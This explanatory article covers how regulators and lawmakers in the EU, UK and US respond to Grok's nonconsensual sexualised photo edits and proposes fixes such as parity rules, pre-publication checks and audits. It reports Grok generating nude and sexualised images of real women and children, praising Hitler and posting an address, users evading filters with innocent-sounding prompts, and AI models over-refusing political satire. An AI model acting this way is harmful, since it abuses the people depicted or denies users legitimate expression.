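The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. The Meta case concerns fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

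By these standards the Grok investigation is not unusually slow. X's first case went faster because it was about things outsiders could check, such as whether the archive of advertisements worked. Judging whether a company understood its own risks seems to take much longer. The Commission issued preliminary findings on 12 July 2024, but the part of the case about illegal content was still open then, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA*, and was still open in January 2026.

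If preliminary findings take as long in the Grok case as they did in Meta's, they would come in August 2028. In X's first case, the final decision came almost 17 months after the preliminary findings, and the same gap would put the Grok decision in early 2030. The Commission could be quicker, since the harm was public and the pictures are easier to assess than a recommendation algorithm. Even so, a woman whom Grok digitally undressed in January 2026 can't expect much help from the DSA soon.

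The Meta findings are relevant to the Grok case. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta failed to assess specific tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated advertisements impersonating public figures. The Commission therefore treats an inadequate assessment as itself a breach, separate from weak protection. Meta's reports had at least identified scam advertisements as a risk, and if that was not enough, X will struggle to defend reports that leave out Grok entirely. However, Meta can still reply, and the Commission could change its mind.

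### What the €120 million fine shows

On 5 December 2025, three weeks before the surge in undressing, the Commission fined X €120 million over deceptive design, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The decision came two years after the case opened and did not concern Grok, but it shows that the Commission is willing to fine X.

eucrim, a journal on EU criminal law, reports that the Commission found X had failed to give researchers effective access to public data. X refused a request from the Delft researchers at about that time, so they had to collect Grok's replies by other means. Without such data, outsiders can hardly check whether a platform's risk assessment matches what its AI does.

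Musk is challenging the fine, and the US government says it will join him, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. A fine over Grok could meet the same opposition and would probably be larger. This is why Vergnolle regards the investigation as a test. Hardly anyone disputes that CSAM is illegal, so if the Commission can't enforce the DSA in this case, she doubts that it will be able to do so against disinformation or addictive design.

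### Ofcom's investigation in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to services such as X, where users can encounter each other's content. Since March 2025, these services have had to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the worst kinds, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. They must also update the assessment before making any significant change to the service, according to the law firm Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. A "significant change" sounds like a lower bar than the EU's "critical impact", so adding image editing to Grok's account should have triggered this duty too.

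Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later, two weeks before the Commission did. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

Ofcom is investigating X but not xAI. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search the web, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover most pictures the chatbot makes, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other on the service. If the pictures are pornographic, the provider must check users' ages. A man who uses the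 standalone Grok to make a nude of his colleague might therefore have to prove he is an adult, but Ofcom said it could not investigate the making of the picture. The man may be committing a crime, because creating such an image or asking for one has been illegal since 6 February 2026.

The Act's main duties apply to content that users share with each other. X could argue that a picture posted by Grok's account doesn't count, much as it could under the DSA. Ofcom seems to have avoided this problem by describing the Grok account as "being used to create and share" the pictures, which makes the user the one sharing them and Grok the tool. X's usual argument, that the person who typed the request is responsible, therefore helps bring the pictures under UK law. It doesn't excuse X, because X itself has a duty to protect people from users' illegal content.

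According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced in February that its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controls. In May, Ofcom accepted promises from X to deal faster with reports of illegal hate and terrorist content, but these promises don't cover sexualised images. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that X had met its first targets under the promises, though Ofcom still had serious concerns.

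On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to concentrate on illegal content. It had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X had changed its systems at once. Ofcom then set aside the questions about protecting children from harmful content without making any findings. The change to the age checks is the clearest result of the investigation so far, but according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the weakness in those checks was not directly related to the reports about Grok, which had prompted the investigation.

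In early December the investigation was still open. Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, the UK equivalent of the Commission's preliminary findings, but it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

### Data protection and criminal law

Data protection authorities have an advantage over Ofcom and the Commission because their rules apply to any company that processes personal data, regardless of who "provided" the AI's output. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data whether Grok edits it in public or in a private chat. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office began investigating X and xAI on 3 February 2026. It is examining how they developed and deployed Grok, whether they processed people's data lawfully, and whether they had safeguards against harmful edits.

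Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X over the pictures later that month. The commission has the leading role in the EU because X's European company is Irish. EU data protection law also requires a company to assess the impact on people's rights before it starts any processing that is likely to put those rights at high risk. Unlike the DSA's rule, this one applies to companies of every size, so it would also cover a small platform that adds an image editor.

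French authorities opened a criminal investigation of Grok's sexual deepfakes on 2 January 2026, after two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel, raised the matter. In March, according to a Le Monde article that Vergnolle cites, prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value. The suspicion may never lead to a charge. If prosecutors proved it, X could no longer describe the missing risk assessment as an oversight, because its owner would have wanted the risk.

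## What do bans on the tool itself change?

A removal request or a lawsuit usually starts with a picture. Someone has to find it, and a court may then have to decide whether the user or the company provided it. A ban on the tool avoids both steps because the company breaks the law by offering a system that digitally undresses people, regardless of who counts as a picture's author or whether anyone has posted it. Such a ban can therefore cover pictures in private chats, which the Take It Down Act and most of the UK's Online Safety Act leave out.

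The EU and Minnesota both adopted bans on the tool itself in 2026 but wrote them very differently, and a court has put Minnesota's on hold.

### What the EU prohibits

The EU ban, part of the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission proposed amendments to simplify the Act in November 2025 without the ban, and the Council, which represents the national governments, added it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

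The amendments added two points to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices, and Jarovsky (2026) quotes both in full in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person engaged in "sexually explicit activities", without the person's consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, as a 2011 EU directive defines it.

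The second point applies regardless of consent, but it exempts people who have a legal right to make such material under national law. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from an association of hotlines for reporting CSAM, gives criminal investigations and authorised testing of AI systems as examples. Testing matters because a company can't easily find out whether its model will make illegal pictures without prompting it to.

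The ban mainly binds the "provider", the company that develops a system and offers it under its own name, which for Grok is xAI. It also binds the "deployer". In the AI Act, this means someone who uses a system professionally, though elsewhere it means the company that offers the system to the public. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the forbidden material, as an advertising agency would if it used AI to make a nude image of a fashion model without her consent. The Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so a man who uses it at home to make a nude image of a colleague is subject to national criminal law instead.

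This is almost the reverse of X's position in January 2026, when the company threatened users with consequences and left its own model running.

### When is a general chatbot banned?

A website that advertises itself as a way to undress people is a simple case. Grok is harder, because people use it for many other things. Under Article 5(1a), a regulator would have to ask:

1. Is making such material the system's intended purpose? If so, the provider may not offer it.
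2. If not, is such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification? If it isn't, the provider may offer the system.
3. If it is, does the system have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that the provider has seen or others have reported? The ban applies only if it doesn't.

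The third question will decide most disputes about chatbots. The Commission published draft guidelines on the new prohibitions the day the prohibitions took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until the final version appears, the best guide to what lawmakers meant is recital 12 of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

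According to the recital, safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The provider must account for misuse that it knows about or could foresee, including attempts to get around the safeguards. The recital's examples include removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and letting people report abuse.

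Suppose a regulator sends a general chatbot 1,000 plain requests to undress photographs of adults. It refuses 990 and produces ten nudes.

The answer to the first question is no, because nobody designed the chatbot for this. The answer to the second is almost certainly yes. Everyone in the industry has known since January 2026 that users make such requests, and a user who is refused can try again. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one picture.

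The third question has no numerical answer, because neither the article nor the recital sets a permitted failure rate. If users sent the chatbot 100,000 requests for nudes a day and it blocked 99% of them, it would still produce 1,000 nudes daily. Competitors' performance would matter a lot. If similar chatbots let through one request in 10,000, this company's safeguards are well behind the state of the art. If they also let through one in 100, the company has a better defence, but it must still show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

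If the company studies the ten failures and blocks the wording behind them within days, it is correcting misuse as the article requires. If the same wording still works three months later, the company is probably breaking the law, even if its overall refusal rate is high.

The EU ban's rule on circumvention would weaken xAI's excuse that "adversarial users" had got past Grok's safeguards with innocent-sounding words. A provider has to anticipate such wording because it is not a technical modification. Retraining a downloaded open model on pornography is much more likely to count as one.

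In March, MEPs wanted to exempt systems with "effective safety measures" that prevent users from making such images, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. That wording focuses on results. The final text gives companies more room to argue about what was reasonable. The guidelines will have to limit that if regulators are to treat similar chatbots alike.

### Consent, and the bikini again

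The EU rule requires the depicted person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to the particular generation or manipulation. Posting a holiday photograph or clicking "accept" on a platform's general terms does not meet that requirement. X's policy accepts an approving reply as consent, but if the picture shows the person naked, such a reply would probably come too late under the EU rule, which requires consent to the making of the picture.

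A general chatbot cannot reliably check who is in a photograph or what she agreed to, so the safest policy for its provider is to refuse every request for a realistic nude of a real person, including requests from people who want one of themselves.

The ban does not cover ordinary bikini edits, the kind of picture that caused most of the trouble on X. Recital 12 defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It expressly excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal none of these. Unlike the list in the US Take It Down Act, this one includes buttocks, so some pictures of people in very small swimwear may be covered. Fewer than half of the abusive requests in the Delft researchers' data asked for more nudity, so a good deal of what Grok made would probably remain legal to generate under this ban.

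The rule on CSAM may have a similar gap. The 2011 directive defines such material mainly as depictions of sexually explicit conduct or of a child's sexual organs for sexual purposes, and a picture of a child in a bikini may show neither.

In the policy brief *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies the effects of automated systems, welcomed the ban but wanted lawmakers to make sure that it did not affect legitimate uses. The final recitals partly address this concern. They exempt apps for trying on clothes and medical simulations if intimate parts stay covered or the person consents, and they also exempt cartoonish or physically impossible nudes. A company may also develop a model capable of making nudes, as long as it adds adequate safeguards before offering the model.

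### Fines and the first days

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies (Jarovsky), so a nudification website with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. National authorities can also take unsafe AI products off the EU market (Euronews, 2026), and a small website probably has more to fear from that than from the fine.

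Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the main enforcers of the ban are national market surveillance authorities, which check the safety of products. But the amended Act gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group develops both. xAI develops both Grok and the model behind it, so the AI Office would probably handle a case against Grok.

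The ban had little visible effect on its first day. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP who has been targeted with deepfakes, compared it to "a speed limit without speed cameras". Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, checked the ten most popular nudification websites for the Green group in the European Parliament. Nine were still accessible in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which was governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The websites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU.

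A check on the first afternoon can't show whether the ban works, because authorities hadn't had time to complete a case. But these websites had known about the deadline for months, and they are legally the easiest cases because their purpose is to undress people. If most of them are still online in mid-2027, Schilling's criticism will be much stronger.

The Estonian website suggests that a ban's effect depends on whether authorities can reach the operator. They can easily reach a company based in the EU, but a website with anonymous owners in another part of the world can ignore a fine. Regulators then have to go through the companies that help people find the website. The Commission has already used its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta how they stop nudification tools from spreading, Techkoll reports. The new ban should help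 there, because the app stores can no longer treat such tools only as a breach of their own guidelines.

xAI is a far easier target than those websites. It has a well-known owner, paying customers in Europe and a sister company in Ireland. Although lawmakers wrote much of the ban with small nudification apps in mind, regulators may find it easiest to enforce against a large platform with an AI feature.

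### Minnesota's stricter law

Minnesota's law took effect on 1 August 2026. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The state senate passed it unanimously, and only one member of the house did not support it. Victims can sue for damages, and companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

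The penalty applies to each unlawful access, download or use. xAI calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 such images could owe up to $50 billion, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, though a judge could impose much less. xAI also says that the law has no "safe harbor", so a company is liable for a forbidden image however good its safeguards were. If that is right, the chatbot that refused 990 requests out of 1,000 might be legal in the EU, but its ten failures could cost the company up to $5 million in Minnesota.

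xAI asked a federal court to stop the law on 29 July, three days before it took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order because the company had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit. xAI had argued that it would lose money and users by moderating more heavily. Frank answered that a court could deal with that later, and found that "the balance of the equities weighs heavily in favor of the State", as quoted in Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment.

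The US Justice Department largely supported xAI's free-speech arguments in a statement to the court. It relied on an executive order in which President Trump sought to restrict state regulation of AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the statement matters mainly as a sign of the federal government's position.

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit federal appeals court suspended enforcement of the law while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* describes the court as siding with xAI, which is true of the injunction. Courts usually consider an appeal's chances before granting such an order, but it doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. Minnesota says it will keep defending the law.

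### Is Minnesota's law too broad?

xAI calls the law an overbroad ban on speech and on "the tools of visual expression". It says that the law could cover pictures of shirtless men, harmless pictures in swimwear, and satire. Its example is an AI-made image of two well-known politicians, JB Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers.

Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who has no sympathy for nudification apps or for Musk, thinks xAI is right about the law. *Nudify stories* (Masnick, 2026) starts from strict scrutiny, the test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must show that such a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, using the least restrictive means available.

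Minnesota had already passed that test once. In 2020 its Supreme Court upheld an older state law against distributing private sexual images. The court relied on several limits in that law:

- it defined the images narrowly and applied only where the person could expect privacy;
- it covered only intentional distribution;
- it had seven exemptions, including ones for medicine, science and matters of public interest;
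- it applied only if the person had not consented;
- it covered only private speech.

Masnick objects that the legislature had these instructions and ignored them. His best example, in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), is that the new law also covers consensual images, so xAI could owe $500,000 because a user edited a photograph of himself, even if he liked the result.

The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, a free-speech group, supported an earlier version of the bill in February but now opposes the law. It says the final version does not balance free speech against the needs of victims. Masnick thinks the group should have realised this earlier. Its change of position shows that the criticism isn't only a defence of Musk's business.

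In reply to xAI's request for an emergency order, the state's attorney general argued that the company's delay showed there was no emergency. That argument persuaded Judge Frank but does not answer Masnick. On the constitutional question, the state can point to the harm, which Frank called "undisputed", and note that the law imposes civil penalties on companies rather than imprisoning anyone for speech. It could also argue that a chatbot can't check consent, so a consent exception would let abusers get a nude image by lying.

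That last argument explains why a company might refuse all such requests, but not why the state should punish a company when the person in the picture agreed. An exception for proven consent would remove Masnick's best example and do victims very little harm.

The EU text contains many of the limits that he finds missing in Minnesota. It applies only to non-consensual, realistic pictures of identifiable people, and it lets a provider defend itself by showing that its safeguards were adequate. Recital 14 cites these limits to justify the interference with free expression. They still wouldn't protect all of xAI's examples. A picture of a shirtless man would be allowed because the recital mentions only female breasts. But a realistic picture of a politician as a sumo wrestler, seen from behind, would show exposed buttocks, and the recital makes no exception for realistic satire.

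A US version of the EU ban would therefore have a better chance in court than Minnesota's law, though the First Amendment limits speech restrictions more than the EU's rules on free expression do.

Section 230 creates another difficulty in the United States, because it overrides state laws that conflict with it. If a court decided that Grok's users provide the pictures, xAI could argue that Minnesota may not hold it liable for them. Authorship, which a ban on the tool is supposed to make irrelevant, would then matter again. Minnesota could reply that it is regulating what xAI's software does and that xAI helps create every picture. The more xAI describes Grok's pictures as its own protected speech, the harder it becomes for xAI to argue that somebody else provided them.

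### The British plan

The British government announced in December 2025 that it would make nudification tools illegal. In January 2026, during the Grok scandal, it said it would do this through the Crime and Policing Bill, which was then before Parliament. The ban would make it a crime for companies to supply tools designed to make intimate images without consent.

The word "designed" is the weak point of that plan. It covers a website built to undress people, but xAI would say that it designed Grok as a general assistant. The EU's second test, which considers foreseeable results and missing safeguards, closes this gap. Without a similar test, a British ban on tools would leave Grok covered only by the laws on creating and sharing the pictures, and Ofcom has said that it can't investigate the making of a picture in the standalone app.

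### Would existing law have been enough?

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, at first doubted that the EU needed a new ban. She told MEPs that existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, were already enough to ensure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on the ban, disagreed, telling Euronews that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty".

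Virkkunen had a point about X, because the Digital Services Act already required the platform to assess the risks of Grok's public pictures, including the bikini edits that the new ban leaves out. If the Commission had enforced that duty in 2025, it might have prevented much of the scandal. A new ban does not help if the authorities are just as slow to enforce it. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* calls on the Commission to punish platforms faster and more consistently, with substantial fines.

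The ban applies to both the standalone Grok app and small nudification websites. The Digital Services Act probably doesn't cover the app, and it certainly doesn't cover a small website in the way it covers X. A breach of the ban is also simpler to prove, because the Commission can begin by asking the chatbot for a picture, whereas under the Digital Services Act it has to show that X's analysis of its own risks was inadequate.

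The advantage is smaller for a chatbot with some safeguards, because xAI could dispute for years whether its filters were "reasonable and adequate", much as platforms now dispute whether their risk assessments were diligent. The ban will probably work best against tools with no safeguards and against companies that learn of a failure and don't fix it.

### Everything that isn't a nude

Neither ban would have stopped Grok from praising Hitler, denying the Holocaust or publishing what looked like a man's home address, and lawmakers could not easily ban those outputs the same way. A realistic nude of a real person who has not agreed to it is almost always harmful, so a company can block the whole category and lose little. But a chatbot that refused to write about the Holocaust or give any address would turn away history students and people looking for a restaurant.

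The bans also don't depend on what a company forbids its users to do. If Grok makes a bikini picture of a stranger, the user who requested it could lose their account under X's current rules, but xAI would still be complying with the EU's ban.

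## What would make a company follow its own rules?

xAI could comply with the EU's ban and still let Grok do things for which X suspends its users. A parity rule would close that gap. Under such a rule, a company judges its AI's output by the rules it sets for users, and if the AI keeps breaking them, the company has to switch off the feature responsible. This would cover more than nudes, because X also forbids hateful posts and the publication of a stranger's home address.

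Some officials already judge Grok by the company's own rules. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General wrote in January 2026 that some of Grok's pictures of children "violated the terms of service of the application". X also says that its rules apply however content is made, but it has not announced any penalty for Grok.

### Strikes for a chatbot

Platforms often punish users in steps, warning them after the first breach and closing their accounts after several. The table applies an invented series of such penalties to Grok in early January 2026. The New York Times' estimate implies that Grok was then posting about 8,300 sexualised images of women an hour. Nobody knows how many showed real women who had not agreed, so this example assumes only one in 100, or 83 an hour.

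| Confirmed breach | Penalty for a user | Time Grok would need to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Warning | 43 seconds |
| Second | No posting for a day | 1 minute 27 seconds |
| Third | No posting for a week | 2 minutes 10 seconds |
| Fourth | Permanent suspension | 2 minutes 53 seconds |

The times assume that moderators confirm every breach at once, and they leave out the time Grok would have spent suspended.

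This ladder would also ban a very careful chatbot. Grok was posting about 490,000 images a day. At that rate, a model that broke the rules once in a million images would break them about every two days and lose its account in a little over a week. The company has to measure the share of an AI's images that break the rules, because counting breaches works only for people, who post far fewer images.

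Suppose reviewers check a random 2,000 of the AI's images every day, and the company must suspend image editing if three or more break the rules. Fontana and colleagues found a rate of about 3% in February and March, which would put about 60 violations in a day's sample. A model that fails once in 10,000 images would reach three by chance about once every two and a half years. For sexual images of children, a single confirmed case could be enough to require suspension.

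The suspension should also last until the feature passes the test, because a week's suspension may improve a user's behaviour but won't change a model. Google voluntarily did roughly this when it switched off Gemini's image generation until it had a fix.

A company can also act faster against a feature than against a person, because a feature like Grok's image editing doesn't need an appeals process. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has asked Meta for clear information and a fair appeals process when it permanently disables accounts, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026). People who use image editing for harmless things would lose it for a while, though they could still ask Grok questions.

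If a parity rule had made X and xAI switch off image editing on 28 December 2025, when they say they learned of the problem, Grok would not have edited any photographs during the surge that began three days later. Daily samples would probably have revealed the problem months earlier.

X could adopt such a rule at any time, but it is less clear who could force it to. The EU requires platforms to enforce their rules objectively, but that duty may not cover a platform's own posts. In the United States, DiResta and Szóka suggest that the FTC could accuse X of deceiving consumers, since X promises "zero tolerance" of child sexual exploitation and bans nonconsensual intimate imagery. The FTC has already accused Aylo, Pornhub's parent company, of failing to moderate child sexual abuse material as promised, and Aylo settled.

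Under both approaches, a company can avoid trouble by promising less. If X had to hold Grok to the rules it sets for users, it might relax those rules for everybody. A parity rule would therefore work best on top of legal minimum standards that a company can't rewrite.

### What punishing users can achieve

X's answer is that users should be responsible for what they request. They should, and the Delft data suggest how much that would help. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 people. If X had suspended each person immediately after their first case, it would have prevented 687, or 45%. The other 839 would still have happened, because each was the first the researchers saw from that person.

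The real benefit could be larger. Some of those people had probably done it before, since the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's replies, and quick suspensions might also deter others. It could be smaller if suspended users opened new accounts. Either way, X can punish users and restrict Grok at the same time.

### Checking the picture before anyone sees it

A parity rule takes effect only after Grok has posted some forbidden pictures. Fontana and colleagues want platforms to check before posting whether an edit sexualises a real person, using the original photograph, the conversation and the finished image together. A filter that checks only for nudity or sexual words would miss many of the cases they found.

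AI Forensics found far fewer people in minimal clothing in Grok's images by mid-January, which is some evidence that safeguards like these work. The paywall was introduced during the same period and may have changed what people asked for, so the safeguards may not account for the whole drop. Plain requests had been enough to produce the images, so even a mediocre check would have stopped a large part of the surge.

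The main drawback of a check is that it also blocks harmless pictures. The Delft researchers' AI model flagged 5.3% of the conversations, and their human reviewer rejected 42% of those flags. Used as an automatic filter, the model would have wrongly blocked about 2% of the pictures Grok made. The researchers wanted a model that missed very little, because a person would check the results, so a filter built to block pictures automatically could make fewer of these mistakes.

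X could also have people review what the filter flags. At 490,000 images a day and the same mix of requests as in March, they would have to review about 26,000 a day. If each took 30 seconds, X would need about 27 people working eight-hour shifts. xAI can afford that, but the work is unpleasant. The Delft researchers had only one person review the flagged conversations, to limit how many researchers saw such material.

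For a small firm whose tool makes 1,000 images a day, the same calculation gives 53 pictures and less than half an hour of work. The filter could be a bigger burden, although the Delft researchers used a model that anyone can download for free.

Satire is a more serious concern, because cautious companies may block too much of it. The Oversight Board asked ten AI models for political criticism and satire about various governments. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, the models often cited local laws as a reason to refuse, even though the researchers were in Australia, where those laws don't apply. The models refused more than twice as often when the request concerned a repressive government, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026).

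A check for sexualised pictures of real people would leave most political satire alone. It would sometimes block a cartoonish picture of a president in a swimsuit, which X's exception for satire might allow, so users would need a way to appeal. It could also block lawful adult content about invented people, since even the Delft researchers sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person.

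Privacy is hardly an issue when Grok replies in public. In a private chat, software would have to examine a person's requests and pictures, but Grok already processes these to answer. The loss of privacy is greater if the company keeps the material, shows it to staff or reports it to the police. AI Forensics wants EU countries to make monitoring and reporting mandatory for every provider of a general-purpose model, which would extend that loss to many more people.

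In the United States, a government requirement that companies search private messages could even help offenders. DiResta and Szóka warn that a court may call this a warrantless search and throw out the evidence. A law that only required the model to refuse might avoid this problem, because the company would not have to hand anything over.

Aylo's settlement with the FTC is a precedent for checking material before publication. The company agreed to review everything users upload and to verify that each person shown is an adult who consented. But it agreed to this without a court ruling, and DiResta and Szóka think judges should be sceptical of the FTC's broader claim that sharing even one piece of CSAM makes a platform's conduct unfair. They expect that heavy penalties for every missed picture would lead platforms to delete lawful material.

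### A setting for refusing edits

On 23 January 2026, 35 attorneys general from US states and territories and the District of Columbia wrote to xAI. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), they asked how the company would:

- make sure that Grok could no longer produce non-consensual sexual images;
- get rid of the ones it had already made;
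- act against the users who had generated them;
- let X's users control whether Grok can edit their content.

For the last of these, they wanted people at least to be able to stop the Grok account from replying to their posts or editing their pictures at someone else's request, according to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*. They also wanted assurances that the safeguards xAI had just introduced were "effective, durable, and consistently enforced", according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*.

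The letter could not compel xAI to do anything. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* pointed out that most of the states that signed it had not announced a formal investigation. Two of them, Oregon and Virginia, went on to sue in November.

In March, X added a setting that limits Grok's editing of uploaded photos, but did not announce it. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* reports that the setting only stops people from requesting an edit by tagging Grok in a reply. Anyone can still save the photo and give it to Grok another way. To find the setting, users may have to tap a paintbrush icon while uploading a picture and then open a second menu, according to Business Standard (2026). It did not appear on the web version of X or for pictures already posted. The attorneys general may have prompted X to add it, but they got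 much less than they had asked for.

When the "Edit Image" button appeared on X in December 2025, some users suggested uploading photographs as GIFs, which hid the button but made the pictures look worse, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025).

The setting would be much more effective if X turned it on for everyone and let people switch it off. Most people who tagged Grok did so under someone else's post, so Grok would have refused most requests to alter the pictures there, and X would not have needed a filter that recognises nudity. Someone determined to undress a stranger could still save her photograph and post it again, but many of the people who joined in that week might not have bothered. The drawback is that friends would need permission to brighten up someone's holiday picture.

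Even then, only the person who posts a photograph controls the setting. A woman in a friend's holiday picture can't use it, and neither can someone without an account. A platform could match faces to protect them, but the Oversight Board considered and rejected this for Meta in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026). Facial recognition raises problems of privacy, surveillance and bias, and a platform would have to scan many faces to protect a few people.

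### Someone who can stop a launch

A dangerous feature is easiest to deal with before anyone uses it. North Carolina's attorney general called the abuse of Grok "entirely predictable", and anyone writing a short assessment in the spring of 2025 could have predicted it. The EU and the UK already require X to assess such risks, but an assessment does little if nobody has to act on it. OpenAI listed the misuse of people's likenesses as a risk of Sora and launched the app anyway. At Meta, three departments approved the guidelines that let chatbots flirt with children.

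A stronger version would name an employee who can block a launch and who does not report to the product's manager. If the chief executive overruled that employee, he would have to record his reasons and keep the document for regulators. A company could introduce this itself, or a regulator could demand it as part of a settlement.

An employee probably could not have held out for long at xAI. X's safety staff had warned management repeatedly, and Devin Kim says xAI fired him for raising concerns. But a written order to launch despite a warning would have made it very hard for the companies to say later that they learned of the problem on 28 December. An executive who had to sign such an order might also be more careful.

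A small firm that adds an image editor would need only a few pages for its assessment, which might take a couple of days. Testing is more difficult because US law on CSAM is so strict that a company takes a legal risk if it checks whether its model will produce such images. Riana Pfefferkorn and other Stanford scholars want Congress to protect companies that run these tests in good faith. DiResta and Szóka agree and would extend the protection to outside auditors.

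### Counting the AI's violations separately

If Grok makes a forbidden picture and X suspends the user who asked for it, X's enforcement figures go up by one suspension. The failure of X's own product then looks like successful moderation. A transparency report that counted the AI's violations separately would show both the suspension and Grok's violation.

It would need to contain:

- the number of images the AI made;
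- the share of a random sample that broke each rule;
- the time the company took to remove the images and fix the cause.

The share is more useful than the total, because a company that searches harder finds more violations. X already seems to keep some count of Grok's violations, so publishing it would take little extra work. None of the companies discussed here appears to publish such a count.

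A yearly report would have come too late for people whose pictures Grok edited in January. A monthly one might have helped, because Grok had been editing strangers' photographs since April 2025, and regulators and reporters could have spotted the problem in that summer's figures. The company would still be assessing itself, though, and could report fewer violations by defining them narrowly.

### Auditors and researchers

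Outsiders can check such figures. DiResta and Szóka want Congress to consider independent audits to verify that training data contains no illegal material and that companies don't use models trained on it. Such audits would help settle the allegation that xAI trained Grok on abusive pictures. They would not have prevented most of the undressing, because a model can learn to make nudes from lawful pictures of adults.

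EU law has required X to pay for a yearly audit since 2023, but X's risk reports still left out Grok. An audit of the model's behaviour would be more useful. The auditor could send Grok plain requests about photographs of people who don't exist, as the Tech Transparency Project did with nudification apps, and publish how often Grok complied. The auditor should not depend on the company for its next contract.

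Researchers have less reason to please the company, but they need data. After X refused them access, the Delft researchers collected about 60,000 conversations with only about 3,000 requests a day, so granting access would not have been a great technical burden for X. The data includes pictures of victims, which creates a privacy risk. The researchers removed user names, kept the data on their university's servers and did not publish any of the images.

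Other companies are more open. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes expanding researchers' access to the Meta Content Library. This helps them study public posts but is unlikely to reveal much about private chats with Meta's AI.

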